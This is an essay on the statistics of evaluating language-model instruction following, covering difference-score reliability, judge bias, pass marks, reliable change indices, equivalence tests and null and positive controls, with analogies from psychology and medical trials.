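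reliability of the difference = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ − 2*r*₁₂) / (2 − 2*r*₁₂)

*r*₁ and *r*₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, and *r*₁₂ is the correlation between the measures. If both reliabilities are 0.8, the difference has a reliability of 0.60 when the correlation is 0.5, 0.33 when it is 0.7, and zero when it is 0.8.

*The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) reports this effect in well-known psychological tasks. In one, students reported the direction of an arrow while ignoring the symbols around it. People respond more slowly when the surrounding arrows point the other way, and researchers use this delay to measure each person's susceptibility to distraction. When students repeated the task three weeks later, the reliability of their response times was 0.74 with matching arrows and 0.66 with conflicting ones, but the reliability of the difference between the two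 was only 0.40. In another task, the average effect was about the same size in each session, but the effect's reliability was zero.

This problem comes from correlation between the two scores across individuals, or across models in an evaluation. If models that comply more often without an instruction also comply more often with it, subtracting one score from the other removes much of the real difference between models. Correlation across prompts has a different effect, making each model's uplift more precise.

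Suppose several models have true uplifts with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each measured uplift has the standard error of 2.2 points from the paired example. The reliability is then 2² / (2² + 2.2²), or about 0.45, so more than half of the variance in measured uplift is noise. With 1,200 prompts, the reliability would be about 0.76. Many sets of models differ even less. For example, the eight agents in SkillForgeBench all gained between 5.1 and 7.4 points in average checks passed.

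Defenders of difference scores point out that low reliability isn't inevitable. *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* accepts that a difference can be reliable if both measures are reliable and individuals really change by different amounts. Hedge and colleagues found a reliability of 0.70 for one difference, the benefit of a cue that shows where a target will appear.

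Low reliability also doesn't mean that the measurement is bad. *Beyond classical metrics* notes that even a perfect measure can have a reliability near zero if everyone changes by the same amount, because there are no real differences to rank. For example, an instruction that raised compliance by exactly 20 points in every model would be a success by most standards, yet the reliability of the measured change could be near zero.

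*Reliability of Difference Scores Obtained From Nested Data* explains that the right index also depends on the purpose. Reliability matters for a leaderboard that ranks models by uplift, but checking whether one model's uplift exceeds a fixed level requires only that model's margin of error.

### The choice of judge and wording

Adding prompts can't remove an error that affects all of them, such as one caused by the choice of judge or the wording of its instructions. Messing examined evaluations that use one judge and one wording, and calculated how much the results would vary with other reasonable choices. In two applications, one on safety and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the margins of error should have been about two to three times as wide.

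A larger sample can make this problem worse. In a simulation with votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses, Messing calculated 95% intervals from one judge and one wording. Their coverage of the average over three judges and five wordings was reasonable with 100 matches but fell to 78% with 2,000. The extra matches narrowed the interval around one judge's average, which could differ from the average of all the judges.

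On 141 responses from a safety benchmark, differences involving the judge accounted for 73% of the variance, and the wording alone for less than 0.5%. Using three judges with three wordings each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of the original design. Running all five wordings eight times with the same three judges would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

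These corrections are too large for some comparisons because they allow for a change of judge, while an uplift is usually measured with the same judge in both conditions. A judge that is equally strict in both lowers both scores, and at least part of that error cancels in the difference. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used the same judge before and after fine-tuning and found that most of the noise came from the models' own answers. Adding questions would therefore have improved precision more than using a better judge.

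### Errors by the judge

Kaplan argues that a judge's mistakes cancel out in a comparison if they are the same before and after the change. This is true of their effect on the direction of a change but not on its size. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of compliant responses (its sensitivity) and rejects 85% of non-compliant ones (its specificity). If the true compliance rate is *p*, the judge reports:

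0.95*p* + 0.15(1 − *p*) = 0.15 + 0.80*p*

The 0.15 cancels when the evaluator subtracts one condition from the other, but the factor of 0.80 remains. A true uplift of 30 points therefore appears as 24. In general, the factor is the sensitivity plus the specificity minus 1.

The loss can be much larger with a lenient judge. On the ManyIFEval prompts with ten constraints, GPT-4o as judge passed 66% of responses, although only 21% met every constraint. Even if it passed every compliant response, it must also have passed 57% of the noncompliant ones, which would shrink a 30-point uplift to about 13 points.

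Errors that differ between conditions are more dangerous. A judge might be more lenient when a response states that it is following the instruction, or stricter when the instruction produces an unusual style. In the table, the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same as before, except for the change in the first column.

| Change in the instructed condition | True rates, without and with the instruction | Rates reported by the judge | Apparent uplift |
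|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50%, 80% | 55%, 79% | 24 points |
| Specificity falls to 70% | 50%, 50% | 55%, 62.5% | 7.5 points |
| Sensitivity falls to 80% | 50%, 60% | 55%, 54% | −1 point |

In the second row, the judge's errors produce an apparent uplift where there is none, and in the third they make a real gain look like a small loss. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the same problem in studies that use language models to label data. Random errors make estimated effects smaller, but errors related to the variables under study can bias the results in either direction or reverse their sign.

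Kaplan recommends a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same model and should show no difference. An evaluator can do this by running the baseline condition twice. The test is a good check on the margin of error, but it can't show whether the judge treats the two conditions differently, because both samples come from the baseline condition.

To find such a judge, the evaluator needs reliable labels, from people or a program, for some responses in each condition. With 100 non-compliant responses from each condition and a specificity of about 85%, the margin on the difference in specificity is about 10 points. The evaluator would usually detect a drop to 70% but would probably miss a drop of 5 points, which would still add 2.5 points to the uplift at a compliance rate of 50%.

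## Pass marks for change and the meaning of small effects

A composite criterion gives a pass or fail result, so the evaluator has to decide how large a change from the baseline counts as success. The evaluator can apply this pass mark to each prompt and count the prompts that improved, or apply it to the average uplift. An apparent success on a single prompt is often due to chance.

### Prompts that pass by chance

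Suppose an instruction has no effect, and a model complies with each prompt 50% of the time with or without it. With one response per condition, 25% of prompts will pass in the instructed condition and fail in the baseline condition. An evaluator who counts these as successes would conclude that the instruction worked on a quarter of the prompts.

If any increase counts as a pass, collecting more responses makes more prompts pass by chance, because ties become rarer. With five responses per condition, the instructed count is higher by chance on 38% of prompts, and this share approaches 50% as the number of responses grows. Extra responses help only if the pass mark requires a minimum increase. The table shows how many prompts pass by chance under three such rules.

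| Responses per condition | Any increase | At least 20 points | At least 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 38% | 38% | 17% |
| 10 | 41% | 25% | 6% |
| 50 | 46% | 3% | Under 0.1% |

These passes inflate a count of improvements alone, but they don't bias the average uplift, because equally many prompts move the other way. Subtracting the share of prompts that got worse corrects the total, but it doesn't show which improvements were real.

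Chance changes are also common in practice. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, sampled an unmodified model twice on 40 mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. On 9 of the problems, one sample was right and the other wrong, even though the model and prompt were the same.

### The reliable change index

Clinical psychologists face the same problem when they ask whether a particular patient has improved. Their standard tool, the *reliable change index* of Jacobson and Truax (1991), divides the change in a patient's score by the standard error of that change. The change counts as reliable if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

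Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, applies the index to new versions of language models, with benchmark questions in place of patients:

- index = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / *S*
- *S* = √(SEM₁² + SEM₂²), where SEM = SD × √(1 − *r*) for each version

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of correct answers that the old and new versions give to one question. SD is the spread of those shares across questions, and *r* is their reliability, which Cacioli estimates by comparing one half of the samples with the other. The study used 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions and ten samples per question from each version.

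| | Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Questions without reliable change | 79% | 72% |
| Reliably better | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Reliably worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |

The average gains are small because much larger gains and losses partly cancel out. Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse at physics, while Qwen3 improved in three subjects and got worse at law. On most of the stable questions, both versions were always right or both were always wrong. An evaluator could apply the same method to an instruction by comparing the instructed and baseline conditions instead of two versions.

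The exact counts are doubtful, however, because Cacioli uses a single threshold for every question in a pair. For Llama it is 0.167, so a difference of two answers out of ten counts as a change. This is sensible for a question that a model nearly always gets right, since its score hardly varies. But if a model gets a question right half the time, the number of correct answers in two sets of ten will differ by at least two about 50% of the time, even with no change in the model. The threshold for such a question should be about five answers. Cacioli considers the single threshold conservative because separate thresholds by difficulty showed even more change, but it is clearly too lenient for questions with scores near 50%.

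A permutation test in the paper doesn't settle the matter. It shuffles the version labels and counts how many questions seem to improve. Swapping two labels reverses the direction of a change without removing it, so the test can show only that changes favour one direction. The published limits fit this reading. If the directions of Qwen's 560 changes were random, there would be 280 improvements on average, and more than about 299 only 5% of the time. Cacioli reports a limit of 299. The paper also gives two counts of changed questions for Llama, 426 and 591. If the second is right, 70% of questions had no reliable change instead of 79%.

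The main finding holds despite these problems. Even by the lower count, Llama's score changed by at least four answers out of ten on about 300 questions. Among the 952 questions that Llama didn't always get right or always get wrong, chance would produce at most about 110 changes of that size.

Cacioli also checked the results from a single answer per question at temperature zero. For Llama, 329 questions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but 83 of them had no reliable change across the ten samples. The single answers also missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes.

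### Choosing where to draw the line

Medical researchers have argued for decades about pass marks for change. In a *responder analysis*, they call a patient a responder if the outcome passes a threshold, and compare the share of responders in the treated and placebo groups. Grading a language model's response as pass or fail based on its length is much the same.

Suppose the instruction "be brief" shortens the average response from 160 to 120 words, and lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 40 words in both conditions. The instruction sets no limit, so the evaluator has to choose one. The last column of the table uses sample sizes from *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect* (Snapinn and Jiang, 2007) for a 90% chance of detecting the change with separate prompts in each condition.

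| Longest response that passes | Pass without the instruction | Pass with it | Uplift | Prompts needed per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 words | 69% | 93% | 24 points | 53 |
| 140 words | 31% | 69% | 38 points | 34 |
| 100 words | 7% | 31% | 24 points | 53 |
| 60 words | 0.6% | 7% | 6 points | 200 |

The instruction has the same effect in every row. Comparing the average lengths directly would take 21 prompts per condition, whereas the best pass mark requires about 60% more and the worst nearly ten times as many.

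A stricter limit doesn't always make the test harder to pass. Lowering it from 180 to 140 words raises the uplift from 24 to 38 points. In *Should responder analyses be conducted on continuous outcomes?*, Abugov, Clark and colleagues (2023) explain that the effect is greatest when the threshold is halfway between the two averages. They also warn that a small spread can make a trivial change look large. If lengths had a standard deviation of only 4 words and the instruction removed 4 words, a limit at the midpoint would also give an uplift of 38 points.

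Researchers often fail to make up for the lost information. *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (2026) describes a study of 21,435 medical trials, two thirds of which had a yes-or-no outcome. The yes-or-no trials were larger on average than those with a numerical outcome, yet they had larger standard errors and fewer significant results.

Some pass marks aren't arbitrary. If a form accepts at most 100 words, a 101-word response fails, so the developer needs to know the compliance rate. Snapinn and Jiang make a similar exception for thresholds that determine whether a patient needs surgery or admission to hospital.

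### Who benefited from the treatment

A difference in response rates is easy to misread as the share of individuals who benefited. In *Painful dichotomies*, Senn (2016) criticises a medical review in which 59% of people who took paracetamol for a headache had little or no pain after two hours, compared with 49% on placebo. The reviewers concluded that only 10% of people benefited. Senn shows that the same figures could arise if paracetamol shortened everyone's headaches, from an average of about three hours to two and a quarter. Some headaches would then end just before the two-hour mark instead of just after it, and the rest would get shorter without crossing it.

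An instruction can likewise improve the odds of success on every prompt, as in the earlier example with random sampling, but a single response per condition can't show whether it did. In *Individual response to treatment*, Senn (2004) imagines a treatment that succeeds in 700 of 1,000 patients who each try it once. The treatment could always work for 70% of patients and never for the rest, or it could work 70% of the time for everyone. A second attempt would distinguish these cases, because 70% of patients would succeed both times in the first and 49% in the second. Making the same distinction for prompts requires several responses to each prompt in each condition.

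The best-known defence of responder analysis comes from pain research. Moore, Derry and colleagues (2013), in *Expect analgesic failure; pursue analgesic success*, point out that patients usually get either more than 50% pain relief or less than 15%, so the average describes almost none of them. European regulators refused to license any drug for fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition, because the average effects were too small, although Moore and colleagues say the drugs work well for around 10% of patients.

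Their argument applies to some instructions. If "be brief" halves the length of one response in five and leaves the others unchanged, the average length falls by 10%, which describes neither group. But Moore and colleagues calculate success rates by subtracting the placebo rate from the treatment rate, a step Senn objects to. Among fibromyalgia patients, 28% of those taking the drug duloxetine had their pain at least halved, compared with 17% of those taking placebo. These figures alone can't show that the drug benefits a fixed 11% of patients.

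A trial of another drug, pregabalin, used a design that gives better evidence. Doctors first looked for a dose that worked for each patient, then randomly assigned those who had responded either to continue or to switch to placebo. About 15% of the original patients had six months of good relief attributable to the drug. Evaluators could similarly take the prompts on which an instruction seemed to help and rerun them with and without the instruction, using fresh samples.

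Most writers on the subject take a position between the two camps. Cappelleri and Chambers (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, recommend analysing the original scale first and then using response rates to explain the result, since people may understand percentages more easily than average ratings. *Patient-reported outcomes in meta-analyses* advises reviewers to justify a threshold beforehand and consider reporting results for other thresholds.

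Cappelleri and Chambers also show how much misclassification can distort a ratio. In a trial of sildenafil, 48% of men on the drug and 14% on placebo counted as responders. After correction for known errors in the questionnaire, the rates were 43% and 2%. The difference rose from 34 to 41 points, but the ratio rose from about 3.5 to 19. At another threshold, where classification was less accurate, the same correction produced a negative number of patients.

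### Requiring every test or any test

A criterion that requires several tests to succeed is more likely to miss real effects, as the previous section showed for a rule that tests an instruction and its opposite. If a criterion accepts any one success, false positives become more likely with each added test.

| Independent tests | All succeed when every effect is real (80% power each) | At least one succeeds when no effect is real (5% level each) |
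|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5% |
| 2 | 64% | 10% |
| 4 | 41% | 19% |
| 10 | 11% | 40% |

Drug regulators distinguish between requiring an effect on every outcome and accepting an effect on any one of them. The US regulator, the FDA, calls outcomes "co-primary endpoints" in its guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) when a drug has to show an effect on all of them. Accepting any one outcome raises the risk of a false positive, which an FDA podcast explains by comparing it to the weather. If the chance of rain is 10% today and 10% tomorrow, the chance of rain on at least one of the days is nearly 20%. A simple remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of tests, so that each of two tests uses 2.5% instead of 5%.

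When every test has to succeed, each test still has to keep its own strict significance level. Two independent tests at a level of 22% would both succeed by chance only 5% of the time if neither effect existed, but one of the effects may be real. Suppose a model reliably writes longer answers on request and ignores requests for short ones. It would pass the first test almost every time and the second 22% of the time, so an evaluator would wrongly conclude about 22% of the time that it follows both instructions. Requiring every test to succeed at a strict level reduces power, which the evaluator has to recover by using more prompts.

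### Detectable and important changes

A significant result shows that a change probably isn't zero, but it may be too small to matter. With enough prompts, an uplift of half a point is significant. Conversely, an important change can be too small to detect. *Stratified Care for Musculoskeletal Conditions in Primary Care* (2026) uses a health questionnaire for which other researchers had estimated the smallest important improvement at 5.5 points. On the Arabic version, a single patient's score must change by 6.83 points to exceed measurement error. A patient could therefore improve by an important amount that can't be distinguished from measurement error, though an average over many patients could reveal it.

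The *smallest effect of interest* is the smallest change that would matter for the decision at hand. An *equivalence test* checks whether the true change is smaller than that in either direction. It usually consists of two one-sided tests, both of which must succeed. If the smallest effect of interest is 5 points, one test must show that the change is above −5 and the other that it is below +5. At the 5% level, both succeed if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between those limits.

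| Estimated uplift | 90% interval | Interpretation if 5 points is the smallest effect of interest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.5 to 1.5 | Detectable but unimportant |
| 0 points | −2 to 2 | Not detectable, and any real change is unimportant |
| 3 points | −3 to 9 | Undecided |
| 7 points | 3 to 11 | Detectable and possibly important |
| 12 points | 8 to 16 | Detectable and important |

The phrase "no significant effect" covers both the second and third rows, but only the second is evidence that the instruction makes no important difference. Getting such evidence takes many prompts. If an instruction has no effect on average but changes the outcome on 15% of prompts, as in the earlier example, an evaluator needs about 510 prompts for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 5 points. With the 300 prompts in that example, the chance is about 45%.

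*NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark that compares models' scores in English and Korean, has results like those in the first row. With an equivalence margin of 10 points, all 12 models that scored clearly above the minimum were equivalent in the two languages, although a paired test found significant differences of up to 4.8 points for four of them. The conclusion depends on the margin, which matches the tolerance the benchmark allows when setting difficulty levels. A user choosing between two closely ranked models might consider 4.8 points important.

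Evaluators often set pass marks for an average uplift without accounting for this uncertainty. If the pass mark is an observed uplift of 10 points, a model whose true uplift is exactly 10 will pass about half the time, regardless of the number of prompts. On a small benchmark, models with smaller true uplifts will often pass too. With 50 prompts and the same variability as before, a model with a true uplift of 5 points has an 18% chance of passing.

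A stricter rule would require the whole confidence interval to lie above ten points. With 300 prompts, the observed uplift would have to be about 14 points. Snapinn and Jiang call the medical equivalent "super superiority" and suspect that researchers seldom use it because it needs larger trials.

### Why small studies exaggerate

An uplift measured on a small benchmark has to be large to be statistically significant. If evaluators notice or publish only the significant results, those results will overstate the true uplift on average. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin call this a type M error, with M for magnitude. The table shows the approximate exaggeration when the true uplift is 5 points and the instruction helps on 10% of prompts and hurts on 5%.

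| Prompts | Smallest significant uplift | Chance of a significant result | Average of the significant results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.6 points | 15% | 13 points |
| 100 | 7.5 points | 26% | 10 points |
| 300 | 4.3 points | 62% | 6.4 points |
| 1,000 | 2.4 points | 98% | 5.0 points |

With 50 prompts, every statistically significant estimate in the right direction is at least twice the true uplift. The estimates are unbiased if the evaluator reports all of them, because the low ones balance the high ones. Selecting only the significant ones causes the exaggeration, and selecting the best of several instructions or the most affected of several traits exaggerates the uplift in a similar way.

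Calculating power from the observed result hides how low the power is. Someone who found an uplift of 13 points with 50 prompts would calculate a power of nearly 70%, although the true value is 15%. Kotawala likewise considers it a misuse to cite power at the observed effect to argue that a ranking is true or false.

Kaplan found a possible case while developing the drift instrument described in the previous section. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, harmful fine-tuning lowered one score by about 18 points. Kaplan wrote new questions for that behaviour because it had shown a clear shift, and the drop on the new questions was 12 points. Selection is a likely reason for the difference, but the preliminary estimate had an interval from about 7 to 30 points, so ordinary noise could also explain it.

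### Testing the measurement itself

An evaluator can check a method on cases where the answer is known. The same-model null test from the previous section should find no difference, while a *positive control* is a change that should produce one. Kaplan's drift instrument uses both, as does the earlier instrument it is based on, which measures how making models cheaper to run affects the quality of their responses.

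In the earlier study, a judge rated responses from 1 to 7. On 220 prompts, two samples from the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B differed by 0.05 points, well within the margin of error. Another null test used speculative decoding, in which a faster model proposes tokens and the full model accepts or replaces them. The strict form of speculative decoding produces the same distribution of text as the full model alone, so a difference in quality suggests a fault in the software. Kaplan found two defects this way during development. On a Llama model, the final test gave a difference of −0.14 points, with an interval that narrowly excluded zero. This happens by chance in one null test in twenty.

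Null tests are not enough, because a judge that gave every response the same rating would pass them all. The positive controls were two shortcuts that skip some of a model's layers, for which earlier measurements predicted losses of 0.59 and 1.05 points. The losses appeared in the expected order but were about twice as large as predicted. Kaplan attributes this to random sampling and the addition of harder problems. The controls therefore confirm that the instrument detects real damage, but they are weaker evidence that it measures the amount correctly.

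Kaplan set the equivalence bound at 0.3 points before the run. The model passed with its weights stored at 4-bit precision but not at 3-bit. The 3-bit version lost 0.1 points on arithmetic word problems but 1.1 on multi-step mathematics, so the average over subjects is a poor guide to any one of them. The 4-bit version passed on this average, which doesn't establish equivalence in each subject. With 40 prompts per subject, the estimated change in a subject would have to be within about 0.1 points of zero to establish equivalence for it.

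The null test of the drift instrument was repeated on 40 versions of two models. On questions about self-interest, the 95% interval excluded zero for two of the 40, the number expected by chance. In the positive control, a model trained on harmful medical advice gave the desired answer 12 points less often than one trained on correct advice. The model trained on correct advice is a better baseline than the unmodified model because training on any advice might change a model's behaviour.

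Kaplan acknowledges that the drift study did not set its equivalence bounds before the measurements. The study reports the smallest range around zero that contains each 90% interval and leaves readers to decide whether that range is narrow enough. This is useful, but it doesn't replace a pass mark set in advance, because anyone who picks a bound afterwards can choose one that the result satisfies.

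Passing a null test also doesn't rule out every source of error. The unmodified model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between servers, which is roughly the smallest drift the instrument could reliably detect in the most favourable setting. Little change in one setting doesn't mean there will be little change in others. A Qwen model trained on 75% harmful advice drifted by about 1 point when it reasoned before answering, but by 30 points when Kaplan switched its reasoning off.

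An evaluation of instruction following could use the same checks. The evaluator would run the baseline condition twice, include an instruction that models almost always follow, such as a request for capital letters, and write down the smallest uplift that would matter before seeing any results.

### When a small average effect matters

The smallest effect of interest depends on how people use the model. For a service that handles ten million requests a day, a gain of one percentage point means 100,000 more compliant responses a day, and adding a sentence to the system prompt costs very little. The same gain would rarely justify an instruction that made the answers less accurate.

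Small gains can also accumulate when a task has many steps. If an agent has to obey a rule at each of 20 steps and its failures are independent, increasing compliance from 98% to 99% per step raises the share of fully compliant runs from 67% to 82%. A benchmark that scores single steps would show a gain of only one percentage point, even though almost half of the failed runs would be eliminated.

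A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few prompts. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't change, although the scores for two of them clearly did. An instruction that raises compliance by 40 points on 5% of prompts raises the average by only 2 points, but it may be very valuable if mistakes on those prompts cause the most harm. The evaluator should choose such a group of prompts before seeing the results or test the effect again on new prompts, because the most improved 5% of any benchmark will look impressive by chance.

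Small uplifts also require a stronger baseline and a more reliable judge than large uplifts do. Making the judge slightly more lenient or adding an irrelevant sentence to the prompt could produce a 2-point uplift, but neither would explain a 40-point uplift.
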